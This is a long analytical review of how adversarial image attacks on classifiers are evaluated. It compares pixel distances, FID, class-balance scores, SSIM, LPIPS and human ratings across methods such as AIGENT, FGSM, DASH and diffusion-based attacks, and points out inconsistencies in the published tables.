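|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGENT | 0.66 (5) | 1.82 (1) | 24 (1=) | 0.001 (1) | 0.725 (5) | 72.0% (6) |
| AIGENT, tuned for success | 0.80 (6) | 4.1 (4) | 24 (1=) | 0.03 (3) | 0.74 (4) | 91.4% (4) |
| FGSM | 0.1 (1) | 2.8 (3) | 784 (6=) | 1.73 (6) | 0.95 (1) | 99.0% (1) |
| Black-box | 0.23 (2) | 6.58 (7) | 784 (6=) | 1.98 (7) | 0.14 (7) | 88.4% (5) |
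| DeepXplore | 1 (7) | 5.16 (5) | 60 (3) | 0.02 (2) | 0.47 (6) | 45.7% (7) |
| DLFuzz | 0.39 (4) | 2.29 (2) | 586 (4) | 0.17 (4) | 0.88 (2) | 92.4% (3) |
| AutoAttack | 0.3 (3) | 5.52 (6) | 616 (5) | 0.248 (5) | 0.836 (3) | 98.4% (2) |

FGSM ranks first by L-infinity and sixth by FID, while AIGENT ranks fifth by L-infinity and first by FID. DeepXplore moves from last by L-infinity to second by FID, and the black-box attack moves from second to last.

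Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n rows without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

Subtracting the FID rank from the L-infinity rank in each row gives 4, 3, −5, −5, 5, 0 and −2. The squares add up to 104, so ρ = 1 − 624/336 = −0.86.

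This correlation describes Khan and colleagues' table, not attack methods in general, because it comes from only seven rows, which they chose. Without the two AIGENT rows the correlation is −0.90, so AIGENT does not produce it.

The ranking reverses for the same reason that the haze and the blot differed in the earlier example. FGSM corresponds to the haze and moves every pixel by 0.1, while DeepXplore changes at most 60 pixels, some of them from one end of the scale to the other. FID evidently gives better scores to concentrated changes on these digits. Its ranking has a correlation of +0.93 with a ranking by the number of changed pixels, so counting changed pixels would have ordered these attack methods in nearly the same way. These results don't show whether FID should penalise a few strongly altered pixels so lightly.

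The L2 distance agrees moderately well with FID (+0.57). Both rank AIGENT first and the black-box attack last, but they disagree about FGSM, which is third by L2 and sixth by FID, and DeepXplore, which is fifth by L2 and second by FID. Overall, L2 gives roughly the same order as FID, while L-infinity gives nearly the opposite order, so the mismatch with FID is not common to all pixel distances.

### What the Pielou score adds

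FGSM has the best Pielou score, 0.95, which corresponds to an even spread over about nine of the ten digits. AIGENT's 0.725 corresponds to about five digits and DeepXplore's 0.47 to about three. For most of the table, though, class balance adds little to the success rate, because the two measures rank the seven rows similarly, with a correlation of +0.86.

The black-box attack is the exception, with a Pielou score of 0.14. With ten classes, a score that low means that between 90% and 95% of the adversarial images got the same label. By the other measures, the attack is similar to FGSM but somewhat worse. Both attacks change every pixel, and the black-box attack has an FID of 1.98, close to FGSM's 1.73, and a respectable success rate of 88.4%.

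An untargeted attack can hardly produce a less balanced result. If an attack method succeeds on all of the originals, 50 from each class, the most lopsided result possible is for nine classes to turn into one digit, say 8, and for the 8s to turn into one other digit, since an 8 that remains an 8 is not a success. The shares are then 90% and 10%, and the Pielou score is 0.14. The black-box attack's score may match this partly by luck, since the attack did not succeed on every image. Still, a tester would learn roughly one way in which the network fails from this attack method and most of them from FGSM, a difference that the success rates of 88% and 99% do not reflect.

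This matters a great deal to someone testing a network before release, but not to someone trying to get a single image past a filter, for whom any wrong label will do.

### The price of a higher success rate

The two AIGENT rows show how much an attack method's results can depend on its settings. Tuning AIGENT to raise its success rate from 72.0% to 91.4% also raised FID thirtyfold, from 0.001 to 0.03, and more than doubled the L2 distance. The tuned version ranks below DeepXplore on FID.

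Khan and colleagues conclude that AIGENT can make natural images with an FID of at most 10⁻³. On MNIST, only the setting that failed on 28% of the digits achieved such an FID. They also write that AIGENT finds an adversarial image "in every case", which fits their CIFAR-10 results but not their MNIST results.

The other attack methods had one setting each, so the comparison doesn't show whether they could also have reached a lower FID by accepting a lower success rate. FGSM had a success rate of 99%, which left room for a reduction. With a limit of 0.05, it would have made a fainter haze and fooled the network less often, and its FID would probably have been lower.

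AIGENT is also slow. It took about 1.7 seconds per digit, 25 times as long as FGSM. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, it took 35 seconds per image, compared with 0.4 for FGSM. A variant that replaces the fixed neuron states with linear approximations cut AIGENT's times to 1.5 and 31 seconds and, according to Khan and colleagues, did not make the images worse. DLFuzz was even slower, at 30 seconds per digit and 57 per photograph.

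### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The reversal does not carry over to photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz did not work on CIFAR-10, which leaves five rows:

| Attack method | L-infinity | L2 | FID | Pielou score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGENT | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.00009 | 0.927 | 100% |
| AutoAttack | 0.031 | 0.53 | 0.038 | 0.97 | 57.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.071 | 0.92 | 100% |
| Black-box | 0.23 | 13.04 | 0.44 | 0.703 | 76.2% |
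| Output Diversification | 0.99 | 5.34 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity and FID rank the four methods other than AIGENT in the same order. AIGENT is fourth by L-infinity and first by FID, which lowers the correlation between the two rankings to +0.40. AIGENT changes at most 12 of the 3,072 values in an image, but by up to half the scale, and L-infinity measures only the largest change. Compared with FGSM, AIGENT has the same success rate, a much lower FID, a smaller L2 distance and a marginally better Pielou score. FGSM is better only on speed and L-infinity distance.

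On ImageNet, L-infinity and FID are practically unrelated. These are the rank correlations between FID and three measures of pixel change:

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | −0.86 | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| L2 | +0.57 | +0.60 | +0.18 |
| Share of pixels changed | +0.93 | +0.36 | +0.68 |

No measure of pixel change predicts the FID ranking on all three datasets. The number of changed pixels predicts it well on digits but poorly on CIFAR-10, where Output Diversification changes fewer than an eighth of the pixels and still has the worst FID.

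DeepXplore's ranking on ImageNet changes the most between measures. Its L2 distance of 58.04 is the worst of the seven methods, but its FID of 0.032 is second only to AIGENT's 0.00011. Khan and colleagues probably used DeepXplore's setting that brightens or darkens the whole image by a constant amount, because 96% of the pixels changed, nearly all by a similar amount. A photograph altered this way is far from the original in L2 distance but still looks ordinary. On MNIST, DeepXplore changed no more than 60 pixels, which looks more like its settings for covering parts of the image with rectangles. If so, the two DeepXplore rows describe quite different alterations.

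Another pair of ImageNet rows is harder to explain. The black-box attack has a much lower FID than FGSM (0.05 against 0.43), even though it changes values by more (up to 0.4 against up to 0.1). On the other two datasets, the black-box attack makes larger changes than FGSM and has the higher FID, as one would expect. Either the ImageNet images differ in some way the paper does not describe, or one of the figures is wrong.

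### The test on a retrained network

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the adversarial images would fool a network trained to resist them. They retrained the network on a random sample with equal numbers of images from each attack method, then measured the share of each method's images that the retrained network misclassified.

| Attack method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
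| AIGENT | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| DeepXplore | 45% | 46% | 37% |
| Black-box | 42% | 43% | 27% |
| FGSM | 38% | 41% | 29% |
| AutoAttack | 34% | 33% | 23% |
| DLFuzz | 32% | 30% | 33% |

AIGENT comes first on all three datasets, which Khan and colleagues take as evidence that it produces better-quality images. On MNIST, the two best attack methods were AIGENT and DeepXplore, although they had the largest L-infinity distances and would have ranked last by that measure.

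The test targets the attacked network itself after another round of training, whereas a standard transfer test targets a separate model. The retraining set included images from every attack method under test, so a high score means that one round of retraining on mixed examples did not repair the weakness that the method exploits. This is useful to a developer who collects adversarial images and retrains on them, but it is little evidence of whether AIGENT's images would fool somebody else's model. The retraining was also milder than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which makes new adversarial images against the current network throughout training.

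The mixture may have favoured AIGENT. On MNIST, four of the six attack methods change at least three quarters of the pixels, so most of the retraining images had changes spread across the whole digit. The network was retrained on fewer images with changes concentrated in a few pixels, and the two attack methods that make such changes ranked highest. This explanation does not work for ImageNet, where DeepXplore changed nearly every pixel and still came second. A simpler explanation may be that larger changes are harder to resist. The six attack methods had very different limits on how much they could change an image, and AutoAttack, which had the tightest limit on CIFAR-10 and shared the tightest on ImageNet, scored near the bottom.

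The ranking on MNIST also depends on the denominator. The transfer rates count only the adversarial images that each attack method produced, and AIGENT's stricter setting produced them for 72% of the digits. Multiplying each method's transfer rate by its success rate gives the share of all original digits for which it produced an image that fools the retrained network. This share is 34.6% for AIGENT, 37.6% for FGSM and 37.1% for the black-box attack, so AIGENT drops from first place to third. If the transferred images came from the tuned version, which had a 91.4% success rate, AIGENT's share is 43.9% and it stays first. The paper does not report which setting it used. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AIGENT leads with either denominator because it succeeded on nearly every image.

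Khan and colleagues define the score as the result of feeding existing images to the retrained network, but they also say they "attacked" that network in the experiment. If they made new images to fool it, the figures are ordinary success rates. They do not say whether the images they tested were separate from the ones they retrained on, how many there were, or how often the retrained network mislabelled ordinary images. With 500 images per attack method, chance could easily produce the three-point gap between AIGENT and DeepXplore on MNIST.

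More seriously, the CIFAR-10 column gives transfer rates for DeepXplore (46%) and DLFuzz (30%), the two programs that did not work on CIFAR-10 and have no CIFAR-10 rows in the main results. Output Diversification, which did work on CIFAR-10, is missing from all the transfer results.

### Small networks and unknown clean error

All the networks were fully connected, with 5 to 10 hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each. Networks of this kind can classify handwritten digits well, but researchers normally use much larger networks with a different structure for photographs. A network this small would probably mislabel many unaltered photographs. Khan and colleagues do not report how many were mislabeled or whether they removed them before running the attacks, so every success rate may include images that the network would have mislabeled anyway.

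The AIGENT comparison may have handled this differently from row to row. On ImageNet, FGSM and AutoAttack both have an L-infinity distance of 0.1, but FGSM succeeds on 97% of images and AutoAttack on 42%. AutoAttack searches much more thoroughly than FGSM, so with the same budget against the same network it should almost never do worse. On MNIST, AutoAttack also had a slightly lower success rate than FGSM, despite having three times the budget.

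One possible explanation is that the AutoAttack rows exclude images that the network already mislabelled, while the FGSM rows include them as successes. AutoAttack may then have fooled the network on every image it attacked, which would make its three success rates (98.4%, 57.6% and 42.3%) the networks' accuracies on ordinary images. The first two are believable accuracies for small fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is a guess, and a faulty AutoAttack setup would explain the figures equally well. Either way, the success rates of AutoAttack and FGSM are not comparable.

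The MNIST network was also unusually easy to fool. FGSM succeeded on 99% of digits with a limit of only 0.1, while Goodfellow and colleagues reached 89.4% on their network with a limit of 0.25. An attack method that needs only 24 pixels to fool this network might need many more on a stronger one.

AIGENT does well on small networks because it has to reproduce the effect of its patch on each neuron in the first layer. With 10 to 50 such neurons and 784 pixels, it has far more pixels than conditions to meet, so it can leave most pixels unchanged. A first layer with thousands of neurons would give it much less freedom to do this. Khan and colleagues did not test one, so the low counts of changed pixels, and the low FID values that go with them, may not hold for networks used in practice.

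### Settings, maxima and denominators

The L-infinity column shows a preset limit for FGSM and AutoAttack, but the measured size of the changes for AIGENT and DeepXplore. Khan and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 for FGSM. For AutoAttack they used the best reported values, which were 0.3, 0.03 and 0.1 on the three datasets. FGSM's first place on MNIST therefore reflects their choice of limit. With AutoAttack's limit of 0.3, FGSM would have ranked lower, though the correlation with FID would still be strongly negative as long as FGSM's FID did not improve.

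The distances and pixel counts are maxima over all the images, whereas FID describes the whole set. Using maxima makes no difference for FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount in every image. If a method's changes vary from image to image, one difficult digit can determine the value reported for that method. AIGENT's typical L-infinity distance on MNIST may be well below 0.66, and averages might have given a different ranking.

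The paper uses different denominators to calculate the shares of changed pixels. The ImageNet pictures were apparently 128 by 128 pixels, which gives 16,384 pixels, or 49,152 colour values at three per pixel. The paper counts FGSM's 16,384 changes as 100% but AIGENT's 300 changes as 0.61%, which is right only if the total is 49,152. Those 300 values lie in between 100 and 300 different pixels, so the comparable share is between 0.61% and 1.83%. CIFAR-10 has the same mismatch, where the paper divides AIGENT's 12 changes by 3,072 values and AutoAttack's 588 by 1,024 pixels. AIGENT still has the lowest share after correction, since the next lowest is about 12% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet.

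Two entries cannot be right as printed. The paper gives the tuned version of AIGENT an L2 distance of 4.1. But this version changes at most 24 pixels by at most 0.80 each, so the distance cannot exceed √24 × 0.80, or about 3.92. Its rank is the same with either value. Output Diversification's ImageNet row lists 1,500 changed pixels as 97.66% of the image. That percentage corresponds to 16,000 pixels, so the count is probably a misprint.

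The clearest result in the comparison is weakly supported because it relies on FID scores for MNIST. Khan and colleagues cite Harel-Canada and colleagues for the measure but do not mention that the latter object to using it on digits. The scores differ between attack methods by factors of up to nearly 2,000, too much to be noise, but the differences may not reflect naturalness as a person would judge it.

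The Pielou scores for MNIST and CIFAR-10 look sound despite the misprinted formula. The ImageNet scores are more doubtful. Fifty originals from each of 1,000 classes would be 50,000 photographs, which AIGENT would have needed about 20 days to attack at 35 seconds each. Khan and colleagues more likely used fewer classes, in which case the score depends on whether they divided by the logarithm of 1,000 or of the number of classes they used.

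### Which conclusions survive

Khan and colleagues claim in their abstract that AIGENT is "significantly more effective" than earlier attack methods, and they kept this wording when they presented the work at a 2023 symposium on dependable computing. Their results don't support the claim unless it specifies a measure. On MNIST, even the tuned version of AIGENT has a lower success rate than FGSM, AutoAttack and DLFuzz. On CIFAR-10, they describe AIGENT's success rate as better than all the others, but FGSM and Output Diversification matched its 100%.

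AIGENT changes far fewer pixels than its competitors on all three datasets, whichever denominator one uses. It also has the lowest FID on all three, by a factor of 20 on MNIST and several hundred on the photographs. These gaps are too wide for a mistake in the settings to explain. The evidence that its images are better at fooling hardened networks is much weaker, because the budgets differed and the retrained network had learned from the images of every attack method in the comparison.

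Of the 21 pairs formed by the seven MNIST rows, only two have the same winner on all five measures (L-infinity, L2, FID, Pielou score and success rate). AIGENT's stricter setting beats DeepXplore on all five, and also on speed, pixel count and the retraining test. FGSM beats the black-box attack on all five, though the black-box attack has no access to the network's internals. For each of the other 19 pairs, a researcher could reverse the ranking by reporting a different measure.

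## Whether FID measures the naturalness of adversarial images

The argument for AIGENT rests mainly on its very low FID, so it depends heavily on whether a low FID means that images look natural. FID is usually used to evaluate image generators, which can supply tens of thousands of new images. Studies of attack methods usually use between a hundred and a few thousand images, most of them slightly altered copies of real ones. The procedures that alter them are also designed to mislead networks of the same kind as the one FID uses.

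### What the features capture

To get the 2,048 features that FID uses, Inception-v3 calculates 2,048 values at each position of an 8-by-8 grid laid over the picture, then averages each value over the 64 positions. These averages separate fur from feathers well, because Inception-v3 had to learn that distinction to label photographs. They contain little information about where things are in the picture, or about details that don't help with labelling, such as whether a face has matching eyes.

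Adversarial copies get a low FID almost by construction if researchers compare them with their own originals. Suppose an attack method moves the features of image i by a list of amounts eᵢ. Then

FID ≤ average over the images of ‖eᵢ‖².

When FID compares adversarial images with their originals, it can't exceed the average squared distance between Inception features under any one-to-one pairing of the two sets, including the pairing of each adversarial image with its own original. An attack method that changes nothing therefore scores exactly 0, even with five images. One that changes the features only slightly must score low, whatever its images look like.

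FID can also be far below this limit, because opposite changes cancel. For example, suppose a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises it by 0.1 on a random half of the images and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest. The average squared change is 0.01. The mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation grows to about 1.005, so FID is about 0.005² = 0.000025, which is 400 times smaller than the average squared change.

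FID can depend more on the comparison set than on the attack method. Nafi and colleagues report an FID of 6.77 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.8 for 1,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The unaltered photographs scored worse, even though an attack should not make photographs more natural. Chen and colleagues used stored reference statistics from an earlier study, while Nafi and colleagues presumably compared each set with its own originals. FID values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same reference.

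### The number of images

The covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 100 images provide only 204,800 numbers from which to estimate them. The images also vary around their mean in at most 99 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,949 others.

An idealised case gives a sense of the error. Let the 2,048 features be independent with variance 1, and suppose someone knows the statistics of ordinary images exactly. Now draw 100 more images from the same source, so that the true FID is 0. Their estimated variance still adds up to about 2,048, but only 99 directions share it, at about 20.7 each. The term with the square root then comes to 99 × √20.7, or about 450, and

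FID ≈ 2,048 + 2,048 − 2 × 450 + 20 ≈ 3,200,

where the 20 comes from the error in the mean. With 10,000 images the same calculation still gives about 110. Real Inception features are strongly correlated, so actual errors are much smaller than this, but they are also upward on average.

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2020) showed that this bias depends on the generator as well as the number of images. Using the same number of images for every generator therefore doesn't make a comparison fair, because one generator may have a smaller bias. Chong and Forsyth propose computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample.

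Pairing hides sampling error, because when both sets contain the same scenes, most of the error is common to both and cancels. This is probably why some 100-image suites in the 2020 neuron coverage study had an FID as low as 0.10, although using fewer features would also lower the value. With unrelated photographs, sampling error alone would have made the FID far higher.

Repeating an attack doesn't reveal the bias either. When Chen and colleagues reran one of their attacks with three random seeds, the standard deviation of FID was at most 0.1. But all three runs started from the same 1,000 photographs, so they shared nearly the same bias.

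### Resizing and human judgement

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so images of any other size have to be resized. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022) found that common software smooths images too little when shrinking them, and that the resulting jagged artifacts change FID considerably. They also found that if the real images had been JPEG-compressed, compressing the generated ones as well could improve their score. Adversarial changes are often as fine as the detail that resizing alters. Smoothing an image to shrink it can remove pixel-level noise before the image is passed to Inception. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image spreads each pixel into a blurred patch about nine pixels wide.

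Harel-Canada and colleagues chose FID partly for its agreement with human judgement, but later studies weakened that argument. In *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics and Their Unfair Treatment of Diffusion Models*, Stein and colleagues (2023) asked people how realistic generated images looked and found that no existing measure correlated strongly with their answers. They attributed part of this mismatch to the reliance on Inception-v3. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) found cases where FID contradicted human raters and failed to reflect increasing distortion. They also objected to FID's assumption that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, and proposed a measure that uses features from a newer network and does not make that assumption.

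Both studies concern generated images. An adversarial copy of a photograph keeps the photograph's composition and most of its detail, so the disagreement between FID and human judgments could well be smaller or different for these copies.

### Changes that exploit the network inside FID

Adversarial changes alter a network's label by altering its features, and the Inception network that FID uses is vulnerable to them too. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) made poor-looking images that got very good FID scores. They also worsened the scores of real photographs with changes too small to see.

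The second kind of error may be the more common one in comparisons of attack methods. Changes that transfer well fool many networks, so they probably also change Inception's features and raise FID, whether or not a person can see them. FID then partly measures transferability. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one of the eleven target models is itself an Inception-v3 network.

Alfarra and colleagues proposed R-FID, which keeps the formula but takes the features from an adversarially trained Inception network. Small pixel changes move the features of such a network much less. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, computed both scores for the same images. Their subject is counterfactual explanations, images altered until a classifier changes its answer for a reason that a person can see, as when a cat turns into a dog.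 If the label changes and the animal doesn't, the result is an adversarial image. These are their results for five methods on pictures of animal faces:

| Method | L2 distance | FID | R-FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| VSGD | 1.49 | 23.5 | 46.7 |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 12.9 | 37.8 |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| PCG | 1.14 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

REVISE, which minimises pixel distance directly, has the best L2 score of the five methods but the worst R-FID. Its ordinary FID is better than VSGD's. RSGD and RSGD-C have nearly the same FID, but their R-FID scores differ by almost ten points.

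Zaher and colleagues interpret the higher R-FID values as a sign that the older methods' FID scores are partly due to adversarial changes. The changes in ranking support this, but the higher values themselves don't, because distances computed from different networks' features aren't on a common scale. Their own method, PCG, also has an advantage because it generates images using the features of one adversarially trained network, and R-FID is computed with the features of another. Only human ratings could show whether R-FID ranks the methods correctly.

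### A few strongly changed pixels

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, who introduced FID in 2017, found that it rose as they gave pictures more salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels fully black or white. So FID responds to strongly changed pixels if there are many of them. But AIGENT changes at most a dozen values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and averaging over the grid can dilute the effect of so few changes.

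Suppose a concentrated change shifts one feature by 1 at a single grid position. The feature's average over 64 positions shifts by 1/64. A faint haze that shifts the same feature by 1/8 at all 64 positions has the same L2 size, since √(64 × (1/8)²) = 1, but it shifts the average by 1/8. FID squares the shift in the mean, so if every image is changed in the same way, the haze adds 64 times as much to the score.

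In practice, each grid position depends on a large part of the picture, so one bright pixel affects many positions and the factor is smaller than 64. Still, this may be why attack methods that change few pixels got such good FID values in the AIGENT comparison. A low FID is weak evidence that people would overlook a dozen bright dots. This would be easy to test directly by painting 12 random pixels white in each photograph, computing FID, and asking people to find the dots.

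### Scores for single images

The two scores that researchers most often report beside FID are SSIM and LPIPS, and both compare an altered image with its original. SSIM uses the means μ₁ and μ₂ of the pixel values, their variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the covariance σ₁₂ between the two versions:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) ÷ ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)).

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Programs usually compute SSIM on small patches and average the results. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to a busy texture patch with a standard deviation of 0.3, SSIM is about 0.95. On a smoother patch with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same noise gives about 0.67. The L2 distance is the same in both cases, even though noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel.

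LPIPS runs both images through a trained network and sums the differences between their features at several layers, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Lower scores are better. LPIPS has the same weakness as FID, because it also depends on a network that adversarial changes can mislead. Zaher and colleagues therefore report it with both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. RSGD was clearly better than REVISE with the ordinary network (0.61 against 0.85) and marginally worse with the adversarially trained one (0.68 against 0.67).

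NIQE and BRISQUE score an image without comparing it to an original. They measure how far its local brightness patterns depart from those of natural photographs, and lower scores are better. BRISQUE is trained on people's ratings of distorted pictures, whereas NIQE uses only a statistical description of undistorted ones.

None of these scores has an established threshold at which people stop noticing a change. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 216,000 adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures, with L-infinity budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Average LPIPS was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at the three budgets, and average SSIM was 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. They decline to call any of these changes "imperceptible". In their view, a low LPIPS supports claims only about measured distortion, not about what people can see. LPIPS also varied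 widely between images. At the smallest budget, its standard deviation was 0.07, nearly as large as its mean.

### An attack method with no original

Chen and colleagues report all of these scores for the same attack methods. Most of the methods use a diffusion model, a program that makes pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Their method turns a photograph partly into noise and rebuilds it in five steps. At each step it queries the target model for its class probabilities and nudges the picture towards a wrong label, using at most 720 queries per image in the stronger setting. The researchers tried six ways of choosing the nudges, and Latent-ZOsignSGD was the most effective. They can also steer the rebuilding towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability, which they call guidance.

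In the table, accuracy is the average share of images that the eleven target models still labelled correctly, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack method | Accuracy | FID | SSIM | LPIPS | NIQE | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 | – | – | 5.64 | 17.58 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.664 | 0.143 | 5.83 | 18.00 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 0.565 | 0.386 | 7.52 | 26.47 |
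| APA-GC | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.667 | 0.220 | 5.50 | 24.40 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 | – | – | 6.74 | 18.06 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.685 | 0.107 | 5.20 | 16.97 |
| The same with strong guidance | 6.1% | 67.4 | 0.640 | 0.164 | 5.17 | 17.84 |

NatADiff makes a new picture from a class label, so there is no original to compare it with. The NatADiff paper reports an SSIM of 0.179 and an LPIPS of 0.738 but warns that these compare two different pictures of the same class. Two ordinary photographs of a van would also score badly, so these scores don't measure whether NatADiff's pictures look natural. FID, NIQE and BRISQUE do apply. NatADiff scores about the same as DiffAttack on FID and BRISQUE, and worse on NIQE.

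DiffAttack and ACA nearly tie on FID, but ACA's LPIPS is more than twice as high. Chen and colleagues found that ACA redraws much of the content and in one picture adds a second aircraft. A photograph with two aircraft can be natural, and FID can't show that the original had only one. The addition hardly matters if the aim is to produce plausible test pictures, but it is a fault if the aim is to alter a given photograph unobtrusively. ACA also does much worse than DiffAttack on NIQE and BRISQUE, so redrawing the content isn't its only problem.

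The unmodified photographs have an FID of 57.8. Chen and colleagues don't explain this score, but with 1,000 images and 2,048 features, sampling error probably accounts for much of it. APA-GC's FID of 72.0 is about a fifth higher than Latent-ZOsignSGD's 59.6, but its excess over the photographs' score is almost eight times as large (14.2 against 1.8). Neither ratio is reliable, because the bias from sampling error may differ between image sets. Latent-SimBA, the weakest of the six variants, scored 57.6, slightly better than the photographs it started from.

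NIQE and BRISQUE scores also fall below those of the unmodified photographs. Another variant, Latent-SignHunter, has a BRISQUE of 14.90, compared with 17.58 for the unmodified photographs, but it would be odd to conclude that it made them more natural. APA-GC images score better than the originals on NIQE but far worse on BRISQUE. Chen and colleagues saw faults in them, including a distorted brick wall and scribbles on a racetrack.

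Guidance halves the remaining accuracy, and FID, SSIM and LPIPS all get clearly worse as features of the wrong class appear in the image. NIQE improves marginally and BRISQUE hardly changes. Both use local patterns of brightness, which can stay natural while an object starts to resemble something else.

Latent-ZOsignSGD without guidance is better than all the older methods in the table on FID, SSIM and LPIPS together, and its attack is stronger. The comparison of attack strength is uneven, though, because Latent-ZOsignSGD may query the target model hundreds of times per image, while the older methods can use only a surrogate. The same imbalance affects the result on four adversarially trained models, where Latent-ZOsignSGD reduced average accuracy to 9.6% and APA-GC reduced it to 16.5%. Latent-ZOsignSGD queried the defended models directly, so this was not a transfer test.

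### Optimising the score that decides the comparison

Nafi and colleagues built a perceptual score into their attack method, DASH. It runs ten older attack methods on an image, takes a weighted average of the results, and feeds the average into another round, for three rounds in all. It learns the weights by minimising

1.3 × (probability of the correct class) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM).

SSIM is also one of the scores used to judge the finished images, and a method that trains on a score may well score higher on it than the quality of its images justifies. The Carlini-Wagner attack, one of DASH's ten components, is the most useful comparison because its objective includes L2 distance but not SSIM. The target models are adversarially trained and are named here after their first authors. In each pair of scores, DASH's comes first, and SSIM is on a scale from 0 to 100.

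| Dataset and target model | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Cui | 94.43 / 94.38 | 0.0139 / 0.0153 | 41.08 / 32.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang | 94.73 / 94.55 | 0.0141 / 0.0161 | 41.59 / 32.19 |
| CIFAR-100, Addepalli | 95.05 / 94.94 | 0.0131 / 0.0118 | 39.58 / 27.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 93.89 / 95.25 | 0.0132 / 0.0206 | 49.17 / 55.25 |
| CIFAR-10, Cui | 93.21 / 95.39 | 0.0161 / 0.0206 | 50.85 / 51.38 |
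| CIFAR-10, Wang | 92.91 / 95.25 | 0.0161 / 0.0208 | 52.66 / 52.86 |

Optimising SSIM did not consistently give DASH a better SSIM at the expense of its other scores. The CIFAR-100 results seem to show that trade-off, since DASH narrowly wins on SSIM and loses on FID by 9 to 12 points. On CIFAR-10, however, DASH loses on SSIM and wins on the two scores it did not optimise, though two of its three FID leads are tiny.

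This is partly because the two attacks have different objectives. In Nafi and colleagues' setup, the Carlini-Wagner attack gains nothing from further changes once the label is wrong. DASH keeps lowering the probability of the correct class, which takes more distortion but helps its images survive defences such as JPEG compression. On the first model in the table, both attacks succeeded on every image without such a defence. Averaged over that setting and four extra defences, DASH succeeded 99.77% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner attack 84.14%.

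Nafi and colleagues also trained DASH on the same model with LPIPS in place of SSIM. All three quality scores got worse, including LPIPS itself, which rose from 0.0139 to 0.0155. This is probably because LPIPS values on these images are about a quarter the size of 1 − SSIM, so the penalty for visible changes was much weaker unless the researchers raised its weight to match. They call the two versions similar because SSIM fell by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, DASH's SSIM lead over the Carlini-Wagner attack on that model is 0.0005, a fortieth of that drop.

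A separate experiment shows that the scores can rank attack methods very differently even when the methods optimise none of the scores. Nafi and colleagues compared five methods on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Sign Flip, an older method, had the best LPIPS (0.0025) but the worst FID (57.58), while Rays had an LPIPS of 0.0109 and an FID of 30.09. These are averages over five separate sets of 1,000 images, and the differences are many times larger than the variation between sets. The pattern was the same on a second network.

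The number of rounds matters more than the choice of score. With a single round on the first CIFAR-100 model, DASH has an SSIM of 98.48, an LPIPS of 0.0027 and an FID of 16.19, all better than the Carlini-Wagner attack. But with one round it fools the model on only 73% of the images, even when the model has no extra defence.

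## Human ratings of unrestricted attacks: the SCOOTER study

An L-infinity limit keeps every pixel near its original value, but unrestricted attacks have no such limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced the recolouring attack cAdv to produce images that look natural despite being far from the original in Lp distance. Whether a recoloured image looks natural depends on what it shows, since a wall can be almost any colour but a blue face looks wrong. Pixel distances and scores such as FID and LPIPS can't determine whether an image looks natural, so people have to judge the images themselves.

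*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) had 346 people rate both real photographs and images from six unrestricted attacks. People could tell each attack's images apart from the real photographs.

### What earlier studies with raters left out

Researchers had used human raters before SCOOTER. The attack in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) makes images from scratch, so there is no original to take the correct label from. Five crowd workers therefore labelled each image. All five agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019), ten people answered yes-or-no questions about whether adversarial images made sense and resembled the originals.

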